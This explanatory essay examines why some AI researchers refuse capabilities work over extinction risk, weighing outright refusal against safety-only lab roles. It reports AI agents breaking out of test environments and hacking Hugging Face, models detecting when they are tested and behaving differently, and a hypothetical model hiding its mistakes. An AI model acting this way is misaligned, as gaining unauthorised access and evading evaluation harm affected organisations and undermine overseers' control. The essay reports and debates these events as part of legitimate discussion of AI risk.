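# Refusing to work on AI capabilities because of catastrophic risk

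## What counts as refusing capabilities work

Some AI researchers and engineers refuse to do work that makes the most advanced models more capable, because they believe such models could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Their refusal resembles older kinds of conscientious objection, but it is unusual in that many of the people who do the work share the fear. Some who share it take jobs at the companies that build the models and work only on safety. Others at these companies help make the models more capable because they expect that doing so will reduce the danger.

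Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Reduced-precision training is a typical example. Training a large language model takes an enormous number of multiplications. If an engineer finds a way to store the numbers in fewer bits without spoiling the result, the same chips can do more multiplications per second, and the company can train a stronger model on the same budget. In a 2023 review of jobs at AI companies, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, recommended avoiding this kind of work, along with work on better model architectures, optimisers and hardware, unless one feels very good about the company.

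Safety work is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend), monitoring models in use, and testing for dangerous abilities. Before a release, for instance, a team may test whether a new model can break into a mock company network. Because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its intention, a single piece of work can be both. 80,000 Hours calls the distinction "extremely fuzzy", and much of the dispute is about how fuzzy it is.

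Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general models. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A disaster that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential if humanity recovered. People who refuse capabilities work usually have existential risks in mind.

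One concern of people who refuse capabilities work is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. An engineer might contribute to this by building an agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) that proposes changes to a training method, runs the experiments and keeps the changes that work. Some writers reserve the term for a system that designs its successor with no human involvement. The broader sense is more useful to someone deciding what to refuse, because the jobs on offer all involve earlier steps toward that point.

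### The forms a refusal takes, and their price

The mildest form is to decline one project and keep the job. Someone might go on improving a chatbot's answers but refuse to build agents that automate AI research. An expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views on whether worried people should take capabilities roles, tells readers to avoid work on the main obstacles to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks). The expert makes an exception for work that clearly helps alignment or comes with careful precautions, but otherwise advises people to decline "even if there is a learning or career upside". A worried engineer may give up a large upside, since the project they turn down is likely to be one that the lab values highly. These refusals stay between an employee and a manager and leave almost no public trace, so it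 is hard to say what else people lose by them.

A person can also refuse all capabilities work and accept only a safety role at a lab. They keep the pay, the colleagues and the access to unreleased models, but have fewer jobs to choose from. Another expert in the collection urges applicants to ask about a lab's safety teams before assuming that their only options are a pure capabilities job or no job. The expert expects that people can often shift a role towards safety, though not always. When they can't, anyone who accepts only safety work has to turn the job down.

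Someone who finds a way to make models more capable may keep it quiet. That means giving up credit, which is much of what gets a researcher the next job. One contributor to the collection thinks publishing capabilities advances is unacceptable, and advises against even working with colleagues who would miss the "exciting papers for great prestige". Another goes much further and recommends keeping an insight from one's own employer if it would bring AGI six months closer. An employee who does this is withholding work the lab pays for and may be in breach of contract.

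Labs also withhold findings. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, with many passages blacked out. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is much weaker restraint than an individual's silence towards an employer, because Anthropic went on using the methods itself.

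Others never join a frontier lab. They forgo what 80,000 Hours calls one of the best ways to gain skills, contacts and credentials in AI, including technical skills that are much harder to learn elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks that for people early in their careers, this gain generally outweighs any direct effect of the work, good or bad. If so, junior people give up the most by staying out, and their absence also slows the labs the least. People who stay out can still work in the field, for example by doing a doctorate or taking a job at a company that does not advance frontier capabilities.

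Resignation is the most visible form of refusal. Employees who resign give up their salary, their say in internal arguments and any unvested shares, which they do not yet own. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested. 80,000 Hours suggests saving at least six to twelve months' living costs so that leaving remains possible.

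People who resign take their skills and reputation away from the lab, which someone who never joined cannot do. Forms of refusal range from a small break with the lab to a complete one, but a more complete break does not always require more personal sacrifice, and it probably does not always have more effect. A senior researcher who withholds one important result could slow progress more than a junior engineer who resigns.

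### Refusals on other grounds

People also leave AI labs for other reasons, and news reports often list the cases together. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he fought Google's deal with the Pentagon from the inside before resigning in July 2026. He left because, he said, the contract put no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not because of the danger of more capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he had sent DeepMind's leadership a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight; Turner replies that these commitments do not bind it. He objected to the customer and the use, so binding terms would presumably have met his objection without making the models any less capable.

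Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 was a different case, because he was complaining about one lab's priorities, which the lab could in principle change. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Someone who objects to capabilities work itself would refuse to make a frontier model more capable whatever the customer or contract, even if the only client were a children's hospital. The general abilities that help the hospital would be just as useful for any other purpose, and the model would still have them if people lost control of it.

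The objection does not extend to all AI, however. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and he puts the chance of this within ten years above 50 per cent. He wants to halt the training of general-purpose systems, but Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he favours narrower systems for cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

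One person may hold several of these objections. Turner also told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own.

### Why the choice is pressing in late 2026

The labs now report that AI does part of their research. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, by the company's own measurement. METR's November study is something of an outside check. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Human researchers remained in control, and AI served largely as their assistant, according to The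 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is not full recursive self-improvement, but an engineer who makes a model better at research now also speeds up work on the next model, which raises the stakes of fairly ordinary engineering.

Fortune (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, about 700 agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In July, hundreds of AI employees signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already signed a statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV, Amodei puts the chance of things going "really,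 really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks it more than 10 per cent likely that AI kills all humans within the next decade. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview reprinted in The Bhutanese, quotes a post in which he added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. These figures are personal judgements and do not come from an agreed method, but they mean that a researcher who refuses capabilities work need not claim to see a danger that the employer denies.

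### A shared fear and no agreed remedy

Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, so people who share the fear can still disagree about what to do. The 80,000 Hours collection is good evidence that this disagreement extends well beyond the two of them. The organisation asked the 22 people it thought best informed, whom it knew to hold a range of views, whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should be open to roles that also advance capabilities or should avoid them. It published the replies anonymously and in full, with only minor edits. The collection had ten answers when it appeared in October 2022 and eleven by June 2023, so most of them predate ChatGPT and all predate the events of 2026.

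On a rough count, three of the eleven tell readers to stay away from capabilities work, with few exceptions. One of them argues that as long as capabilities outpace alignment, the first effect of such work is to "hasten the destruction of everything". Five lean towards accepting at least some of it, under conditions. The remaining three say it depends on the job, or are sceptical by default but allow for exceptions. In places, they disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. An expert who thinks worried people fuss too much about speeding up capabilities still calls the speed-up bad, all else equal, but judges one engineer's share in it to be small compared with the good that engineer could do from within a lab.

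The answers show that informed people who take the danger seriously give opposite advice about the same job offer. They don't show how common each view is, because they come from only eleven people, chosen for their variety out of 22 asked. Readers also can't tell which of the anonymous contributors received a salary from a lab. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours gave the overall recommendation "it's complicated" and warned that some roles might be very harmful. In the August 2024 revision of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), it used "extremely harmful" in the corresponding passage and asked readers to be willing to leave if they come to think that their work does harm.

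People take three positions on capabilities work. Some refuse it outright, and many of them would stay out of frontier labs or resign from them. Some join a lab but do only safety work there. Others take capabilities roles deliberately because they expect the work to give them skills or influence, or to lead to better safety research. They disagree partly about how likely a catastrophe is. Most of their other disagreements are about how research and companies work: whether anyone can do safety work without advancing capabilities, whether one person's refusal slows anything when others may take the job, how labs treat staff who refuse, and whether cautious employees change a lab before working there makes them less cautious.

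## The case for refusing outright

People who refuse all capabilities work expect someone to build a superhuman system before anyone knows how to make it do what its makers want. Their argument has five premises:

1. No one knows how to align a system that is much more capable than people.
2. Capabilities are advancing faster than alignment, so at the present pace such a system will arrive first.
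3. If it does, someone will run it, and it will probably kill everyone.
4. Capabilities work brings that day closer, and so takes away time in which people might have learned to align the system.
5. The good that a worried person can do through capabilities work is smaller than this loss.

They conclude that a worried person should not do it.

Expert 3, an anonymous contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection, gives nearly all of this argument in one answer, and defends the third premise by pointing to how badly people coordinate. If several teams can build the system, the most mistakenly optimistic team decides when it runs. Suppose that each of five teams independently has a 90 per cent chance of recognising an unsafe system. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Adding a sixth, equally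 careful team raises that to 47 per cent. A careful lab that joins the race therefore adds to the danger unless it displaces a careless one or changes how the others behave.

On the fifth premise, Expert 3 grants that someone inside learns how far the research has got and may influence colleagues, but thinks the lost time far outweighs both benefits. Each conscientious person who takes the work also weakens the message that others send by refusing. Many would count the skills that a lab job teaches as another benefit. People who refuse outright reply that labs hire so selectively that anyone they take on as a researcher could already do good work elsewhere. This reply is more convincing for an experienced researcher than for a new graduate.

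Even Expert 3 allows exceptions. Expert 3 considers a team "somewhat better" if it concentrates on alignment and already declines to publish, and accepts that some capabilities advances are an unavoidable result of the alignment research that most needs to start early. But few people can tell which research that is, so Expert 3's rule of thumb is to avoid capabilities work or, failing that, to do it privately.

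### Research that takes years in sequence

Some research has to happen in order. If the second experiment depends on the result of the first, hiring more people does not make it happen sooner. Expert 3 imagines an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it. In this scenario, humanity survives for five years after AGI arrives, and then someone destroys the world.

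The outcome in the example depends on how far off AGI is, which the example leaves open. Suppose researchers solve a twentieth of the problem each year before AGI and a tenth each year afterwards. If AGI is *A* years away, they will have solved *A*/20 + 5/10 of the problem when time runs out five years after it arrives. If AGI is ten years away, they do half the work before it arrives and half after, and finish just in time. If capabilities work brings AGI forward by two years, they solve only 90 per cent of the problem and everyone dies. If they wait for AGI before starting, they solve only half, whenever AGI arrives.

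Expert 3 is answering people who say that real alignment work cannot begin until models are more capable. Expert 3 concedes that an advanced system would help a great deal, doubling the speed of research in the example, but argues that five years at that speed would still not be enough.

The result depends on the numbers, though. If AGI cut the remaining work to less than five years, researchers would finish even if it arrived tomorrow. A cautious lab might also use its lead to extend the five years between AGI and the disaster to six. Researchers would get as much done in that extra year as in two years before AGI, so the lab could bring AGI forward by two years and leave them no worse off (8/20 + 6/10 = 1).

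Expert 6 in the same collection says that if companies spend more on training large models now, they have less room for a sudden jump in spending close to AGI. That may give researchers more time with models that are nearly as capable as AGI, so they could test alignment methods on systems more like the dangerous ones. But Expert 6 also says that such spending usually involves work that brings AGI closer, and that plenty of alignment research does not need the most capable models. Expert 3's example is a strong argument against waiting for AGI before starting on alignment, but a weaker one against every kind of capabilities work, because nobody knows how much AGI would speed up alignment research or how long the world would have.

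### A rule against taking part

So far the argument has rested on the results of capabilities work. A consequentialist, who thinks that only results make an act right or wrong, would have to abandon this argument if someone else would do the same work just as quickly. Another ground for refusing is that nobody should take part in a project that may kill everyone, regardless of what others would do in their place. Similarly, a hired killer is still to blame even if the client would otherwise have hired someone else.

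Expert 5 appeals to both. Expert 5 compares the situation to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an object on course to hit the Earth, except that AI companies are pulling the asteroid in for profit. Expert 5 says spreading capabilities advances is therefore unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being". (Deontology judges acts by duties and rules.) This rules out publishing the advances, releasing models openly, and showing off results that draw more people and money into the field. The general instruction is as strict as any in the collection: "Make sure your work isn't contributing to humanity's destruction of humanity, or don't work." But Expert 5 does not tell people to leave AI altogether, and suggests finding a company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research closed.

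The best argument for the rule is probably about consent. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient if the patient understands and accepts the risk. Nobody has asked eight billion people whether they accept a similar risk from AI. Some of them have diseases that AI might cure, and would perhaps say yes, but they cannot agree on behalf of everyone else. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, raises a similar objection to Evan Hubinger's admission that he and his colleagues at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans.

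People who follow a rule against taking part in dangerous AI development have to decide what counts as taking part, which is hard. A pretraining researcher clearly takes part, but a recruiter also helps the lab, as does a safety researcher whose work makes a model easier to sell. This is one reason many who refuse outright also object to safety jobs at labs. The rule also tells people to stay out even when they are sure that joining would reduce the danger, which is hard to accept for anyone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives. But people are seldom sure of this, and a flat rule protects them from talking themselves into it when a very large job offer gives them a strong incentive to feel sure.

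### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and says he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

Reports differ on how long Coxon spent at each company. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carries an AFP interview, says he spent three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the three years covered both. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* says he started at OpenAI in 2023. These details best fit his own account, with a little over two and a half years at OpenAI and a move to Anthropic in about May 2026.

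Nobody has published what the Anthropic shares he gave up would have been worth. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) reports that when Anthropic went public in November, nearly 600 employees made an estimated $100 million or more each from their stock options, and thousands more made over $1 million. Someone hired in May would presumably have made far less than those who made the most.

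A week before he resigned, he moved from pretraining to research on making models safer. According to The Free Press Journal, this did not lift his "feeling of impending doom". A week is too short to show much about whether safety work can satisfy someone with his worries.

Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the thread in which he explained why he left. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that many at Anthropic had but were racing to be first because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He was optimistic about coordination, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

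He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview that Common Dreams quotes, that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also said that models can now detect when someone is testing them, which means a model could behave well in a test and differently elsewhere. He mostly objected to the conditions under which labs work, so a binding slowdown might have met many of his objections. Expert 3 would refuse until alignment caught up.

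In November, Coxon gave another reason for resigning. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that he described a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors as a major factor in his decision. The chart expresses gains in pretraining efficiency as a compute multiplier: with a multiplier of four, the company can train the same model on a quarter of the computing power. Coxon thought the curve showed that these gains were accelerating. However, the vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the placement of the points is illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought this made the chart meaningless. The line also runs to October, after Coxon had left, so he must have had an earlier version or the underlying trend in mind. If he read it correctly, his three years of work had been reducing the time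 left for alignment at an increasing rate.

Coxon ended the thread by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway. He urged them to "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

Hubinger's post about the risk of extinction and the lack of a plan for superintelligence was a public reply to Coxon that began "Jacob is correct here". In a follow-up, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. He believed the company was trying its best, and he kept working there.

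His reply gives no reason for staying. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* suggests that he accepts the argument Coxon rejected, that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. This is the reporter's interpretation, but it is plausible.

Coxon has since had doubts of his own. In a conversation at Stanford on 9 November, he said he was unsure whether he would be having more impact "by staying and doing safety research", and he did not rule out going back (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*, 2026). By 19 November he was telling AFP that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies. Neither remark suggests that he regrets giving up pretraining.

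At Stanford, the political scientist Robert Reich also pressed Coxon about the OpenAI shares he had kept. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he would donate the proceeds only if he thought it would change anything. Reich was asking whether it was right to profit from the project at all, and Coxon answered as a consequentialist. A few days later, Coxon promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

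### What a given risk of extinction implies

Coxon and Hubinger agree on the first premise, as does Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

The second premise is harder to check, because capabilities and alignment have no common unit. Nolan reports that executives at both companies say more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, but can do more damage when they don't. This is some evidence that alignment is keeping up in present models, but the argument is about systems nobody has built yet. On the third premise, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models broke into outside systems, so labs can stop for a while.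 But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

The case depends most on the fifth premise, that the lost time outweighs everything else, because people who accept the other four can still reject it. Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours collection thinks the considerations on each side are of similar size. If AGI comes sooner, there is less time for alignment and for cautious people to reach senior posts, but perhaps fewer companies will be building it at the critical stage. Expert 1 says they would probably change their advice if they were highly confident that a month of capabilities progress does much more harm than a month of alignment progress does good. Expert 3 is confident of something close to that. Neither Expert 1 nor Expert 3 offers a measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one.

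A person's estimate of the risk matters less than one might expect. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth (from 10 per cent to 9, for example). Suppose also that one engineer's work makes the dangerous system arrive an hour sooner, which is roughly each person's share if 9,000 people contribute equally to a year's progress and no one would replace an engineer who refused. With eight billion people alive, someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should expect that hour to cause about 900 deaths, rising to about 9,000 at 10 per cent and 46,000 at 50 per cent.

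Getting advanced AI sooner could also save lives. About 7,000 people die every hour, so if AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, having it an hour earlier would save up to 700 people. On these invented numbers, the decision is fairly close for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should refuse. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would rule out should refuse even at 1 per cent. But if delay does nothing to reduce the risk, bringing AI forward adds no risk at any estimate, and if delay lets a less careful lab take the lead, it makes things worse. Someone at 50 per cent who thinks delay is useless therefore has less reason to refuse, on these grounds, than someone at 1 per cent who thinks it helps.

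All three estimates are high enough that someone who follows the rule against taking part would refuse the job. No responsible engineer would open a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and an AI catastrophe would endanger everyone. Such a person could take the job only if they thought the risk was far below 1 per cent, and many in the field do not think it is that low. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

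People who think the risk is high make different choices about whether to work at AI labs. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. That is far above Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent, and both work at labs.

### Sounding the alarm from inside

Some worried people would take a job at a lab, even a capabilities job, so they could warn the public when the danger became imminent. Labs use powerful models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not learn in time what those models can do.

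People who refuse outright doubt that this would work. Labs can reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new recruit may never see the evidence that matters. Someone who speaks out may get only one chance, because even where the law protects their job, the lab can move them away from sensitive research. This tempts them to wait for more conclusive evidence, which may never come. To those who refuse, existing evidence is already alarming, and it has not stopped the labs.

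The best reply is what happened in September, when Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios the next day. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and, as Gizmodo notes, acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. He credited the attention largely to timing, since the post followed a run of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, but his years inside two labs surely made people listen. Hubinger and Marks then gave their own warnings while still employed at Anthropic. So a warning does not have to come from a senior person or contain a secret, and the person giving it does not always have to leave.

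This answers the worry about seniority better than the worry about evidence. According to Infobae, Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures behind the efficiency chart but would not break his confidentiality agreement. Outsiders saw the curve without the numbers. Hubinger's warning was close to what Anthropic's leaders already say in public. An employee who exposed a danger that the company wanted to hide would be in a harder position.

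The plan gives some worried people a reason to work in labs, but little reason to work on capabilities there. Someone who monitors models for misbehaviour is at least as likely to see the first signs of danger as someone who makes pretraining cheaper.

An employee who plans to sound the alarm has a financial reason not to, because their shares in the company will probably fall if anyone listens. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a writer about to join the company says he will arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see his Anthropic shares lose value, but he admits that some risk of distorted incentives remains. A commenter asks why he would accept shares at all, given that he might one day have to judge further training unsafe.

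## The case for joining a lab to do only safety work

Some people who refuse capabilities work will still take a job at a frontier lab testing models, monitoring them or studying how to align them. They expect the lab to build stronger models whether or not they join, and think they can do more to reduce the danger there than at a university or a non-profit.

In September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the abilities and motives of AI systems, released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes him as saying the labs should be taking very careful steps but are racing each other, "kind of blindfolded". He said nobody knows whether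 this will end in a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everyone's death.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, he says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, and he does not think the companies would stop building these systems if he left. The second reason would justify almost any job at a lab, so the case for a safety-only role depends on whether the work reduces the risk. Anyone who gives this answer, including Nanda, is judging their own work. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of what she said because the lab pays her.

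### What a lab has that outsiders lack

A safety researcher at a lab can study models that nobody outside has seen, with computing power that few outsiders can afford. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, said that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Safety research has been moving to AI companies and to non-profits with more money than universities.

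Much safety research needs only a finished model, and outside researchers can use the ones that labs have released. Access to unreleased models matters most when a danger first appears in the strongest one. If a new model has learned to recognise when it is being tested, the lab's own staff can start work on the problem at once, while a university team may have to wait months for the release.

Some people go further and say that nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it first. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* compares this to spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't really test without going to space. This argument is awkward for someone who refuses capabilities work, because it requires other people to do that work. They can say only that somebody should study the model if others are going to build it anyway.

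A lab also decides which safety methods it uses. An outsider can invent and publish a way to catch misbehaving agents, but only the company that runs the agents can put it into use. Someone then has to fit the method to the company's code, show that it doesn't slow the product much, and keep it working when the next model arrives. Even if the inventor works elsewhere, the lab needs somebody who understands the method and wants it to work, such as Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI.

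Employees can also learn what a lab is building before the public does. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays a November Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. According to the report, staff at both companies feared that internal models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and some wanted all new training to stop. A safety researcher who knows what the next model can do can start preparing for it and tell which research the lab has already made obsolete.

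Labs sometimes give outsiders access too. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But a company can decline to invite anyone, or can black out much of the report, as happened with METR's study of Anthropic. Employees may not see everything either. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the organisation was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024.

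Safety staff may matter most in an emergency. Suppose a lab discovers on a Friday that its newest model has been hiding its mistakes, and must decide by Monday whether to keep using it. An outside expert might never hear about the problem, and someone hired that weekend would not know the systems. A safety researcher who had worked there for two years would know where to look, and managers would have some reason to trust them. They could also object in writing, which might matter to a later inquiry. But this benefit is uncertain, because it depends on the researcher being in the right meeting and the managers listening, and by then the researcher has helped the lab for two years.

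Joe Benton had most of these advantages and gave them up when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If he is right, a good safety team can still be too small for the danger, and someone outside may be better placed to press the company to do more. But outside evaluators need labs to give them access, and safety staff are probably the employees most likely to argue for that.

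### Ten people on the inside

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that safety work can be useful even at a company that doesn't care about it. In the best situation he considers, a company has to make a convincing case that its model is safe. He thinks a "rushed unreasonable developer" is more likely, and imagines one that mostly ignores the threat of misaligned models but employs ten people who take it seriously. These ten have little money or influence. Shlegeris calls this a "scary scenario that's worth planning for".

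He thinks the ten can still do useful things, such as gathering evidence of the risk, putting some safety measures in place themselves and doing alignment research. But anything they introduce has to be cheap, use little computing power and make few demands on anyone else, or the company will reverse it.

Demands on colleagues add up quickly. If a company has 1,000 researchers and a new rule takes each of them ten minutes a day, the company loses about 167 hours of work daily, equivalent to 21 full-time employees. The ten would be asking for about twice their own working time. A measure they could run themselves would take only their own hours, and a manager who thought it unnecessary might still allow it.

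The first few safety staff at a company are especially valuable because without them the company might do no safety work at all, whereas one that already has a hundred probably does the easy and obvious things anyway. A worried applicant who follows this reasoning should look hardest at the lab that seems least careful, though it is likely to be the least pleasant place for them to work. The same reasoning counts against resigning from such a lab in protest, since if only ten people there work on safety, one resignation would remove a tenth of them.

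The ten safety staff would need to be good at office politics as well as research, and most useful measures would inconvenience other people. A company that accepts only measures that barely affect it will also reject the expensive steps, such as a long pause in training, that might matter most. So Shlegeris gives a good reason to prefer ten safety staff to none if the company will go ahead regardless, but the ten might reduce the risk only slightly.

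### The charge that safety staff do net harm

Remmelt Ellen thinks that technical safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good on average. Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, which he posted in about early 2024, says that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and market its products. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help the company turn them into things it can sell. Few businesses would buy an agent that sometimes deleted their files, so a researcher who fixes this has helped the sales department even if the model is no more capable than before. (Some safety methods raise capability as well.)

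Ellen doubts that the safety work can succeed anyway. Safety researchers are looking for general ways to contain models while other engineers keep making those models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. When safety researchers study a dangerous ability, their results may inspire colleagues to build it. Managers can also order safety staff to do work they did not join to do. He cites a rumour, which he says he could not confirm, that Google had made DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini model.

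Coxon's career supports the point about recruitment. Anthropic's reputation for safety, which its safety researchers had presumably helped to build, attracted him to a pretraining job there. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion makes a related complaint about the whole company, saying that it clings to its safety mission while building ever more powerful agents.

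The effect on regulation is less clear. Legislators may see less need for a law if they believe that good people at the labs are working on the problem. Ellen expects AI companies to lobby against real restrictions, as other technology companies do, and their lobbyists may point to safety staff to argue that a law is unnecessary. But safety staff such as Hubinger and Marks have given some of the most quoted warnings of 2026, and SMARTmania reports that members of safety teams are over-represented in Palisade's interviews. Politicians who want a strict law can quote these staff to support it.

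Ellen had also complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board sent idealistic people to the labs. Some of the jobs on it, such as prompt engineer and IT support, had little to do with safety. He says 80,000 Hours removed one listing because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had, but changed little else. Applicants who want to do only safety work therefore can't assume that a job listed there is a safety job. In the comments, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that the organisation disagreed and thought working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

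Another commenter argued that if a worried person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less motivated will take it, and the company will still use its safety team to look good, almost as effectively. The commenter added that people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, so a lab where someone keeps arguing that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than a lab where nobody does. Whether this happens in practice is disputed. The commenter thought safety research funded from outside the labs was probably better still.

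This defence works only if the person the lab would otherwise hire is nearly as good at making the lab look responsible but clearly worse at making it safe. That is plausible, because a company can advertise the size of its safety team whoever is in it, but it needs skilled people to build a monitor that works. If the other person would do both jobs equally well, the worried person does neither harm nor good by joining.

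Someone else had asked why it would be worse for these posts to go to people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, than to anyone else. Ellen answered that looking at this only as one person's decision can be limiting. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would notice that it might have to restrict the labs' work. He would rather the labs hired "less talented sketchy-looking people". Another participant suggested that a lab gains some of the good reputation of an organisation known for doing good when that organisation recommends it.

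Ellen says little about a major drawback of his plan. If skilled safety researchers stay away, the labs' models will probably be less safe until the public or governments react, and they may not react in time. His plan depends on restrictions arriving soon enough to make up for this. That was unlikely in early 2024, when few people outside the field were paying attention, but it looks somewhat more likely after the public alarm of 2026. Even so, a single researcher who declines a safety job today contributes very little to the collective change Ellen wants, while the lab loses all of that researcher's work.

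### When safety work makes a release possible

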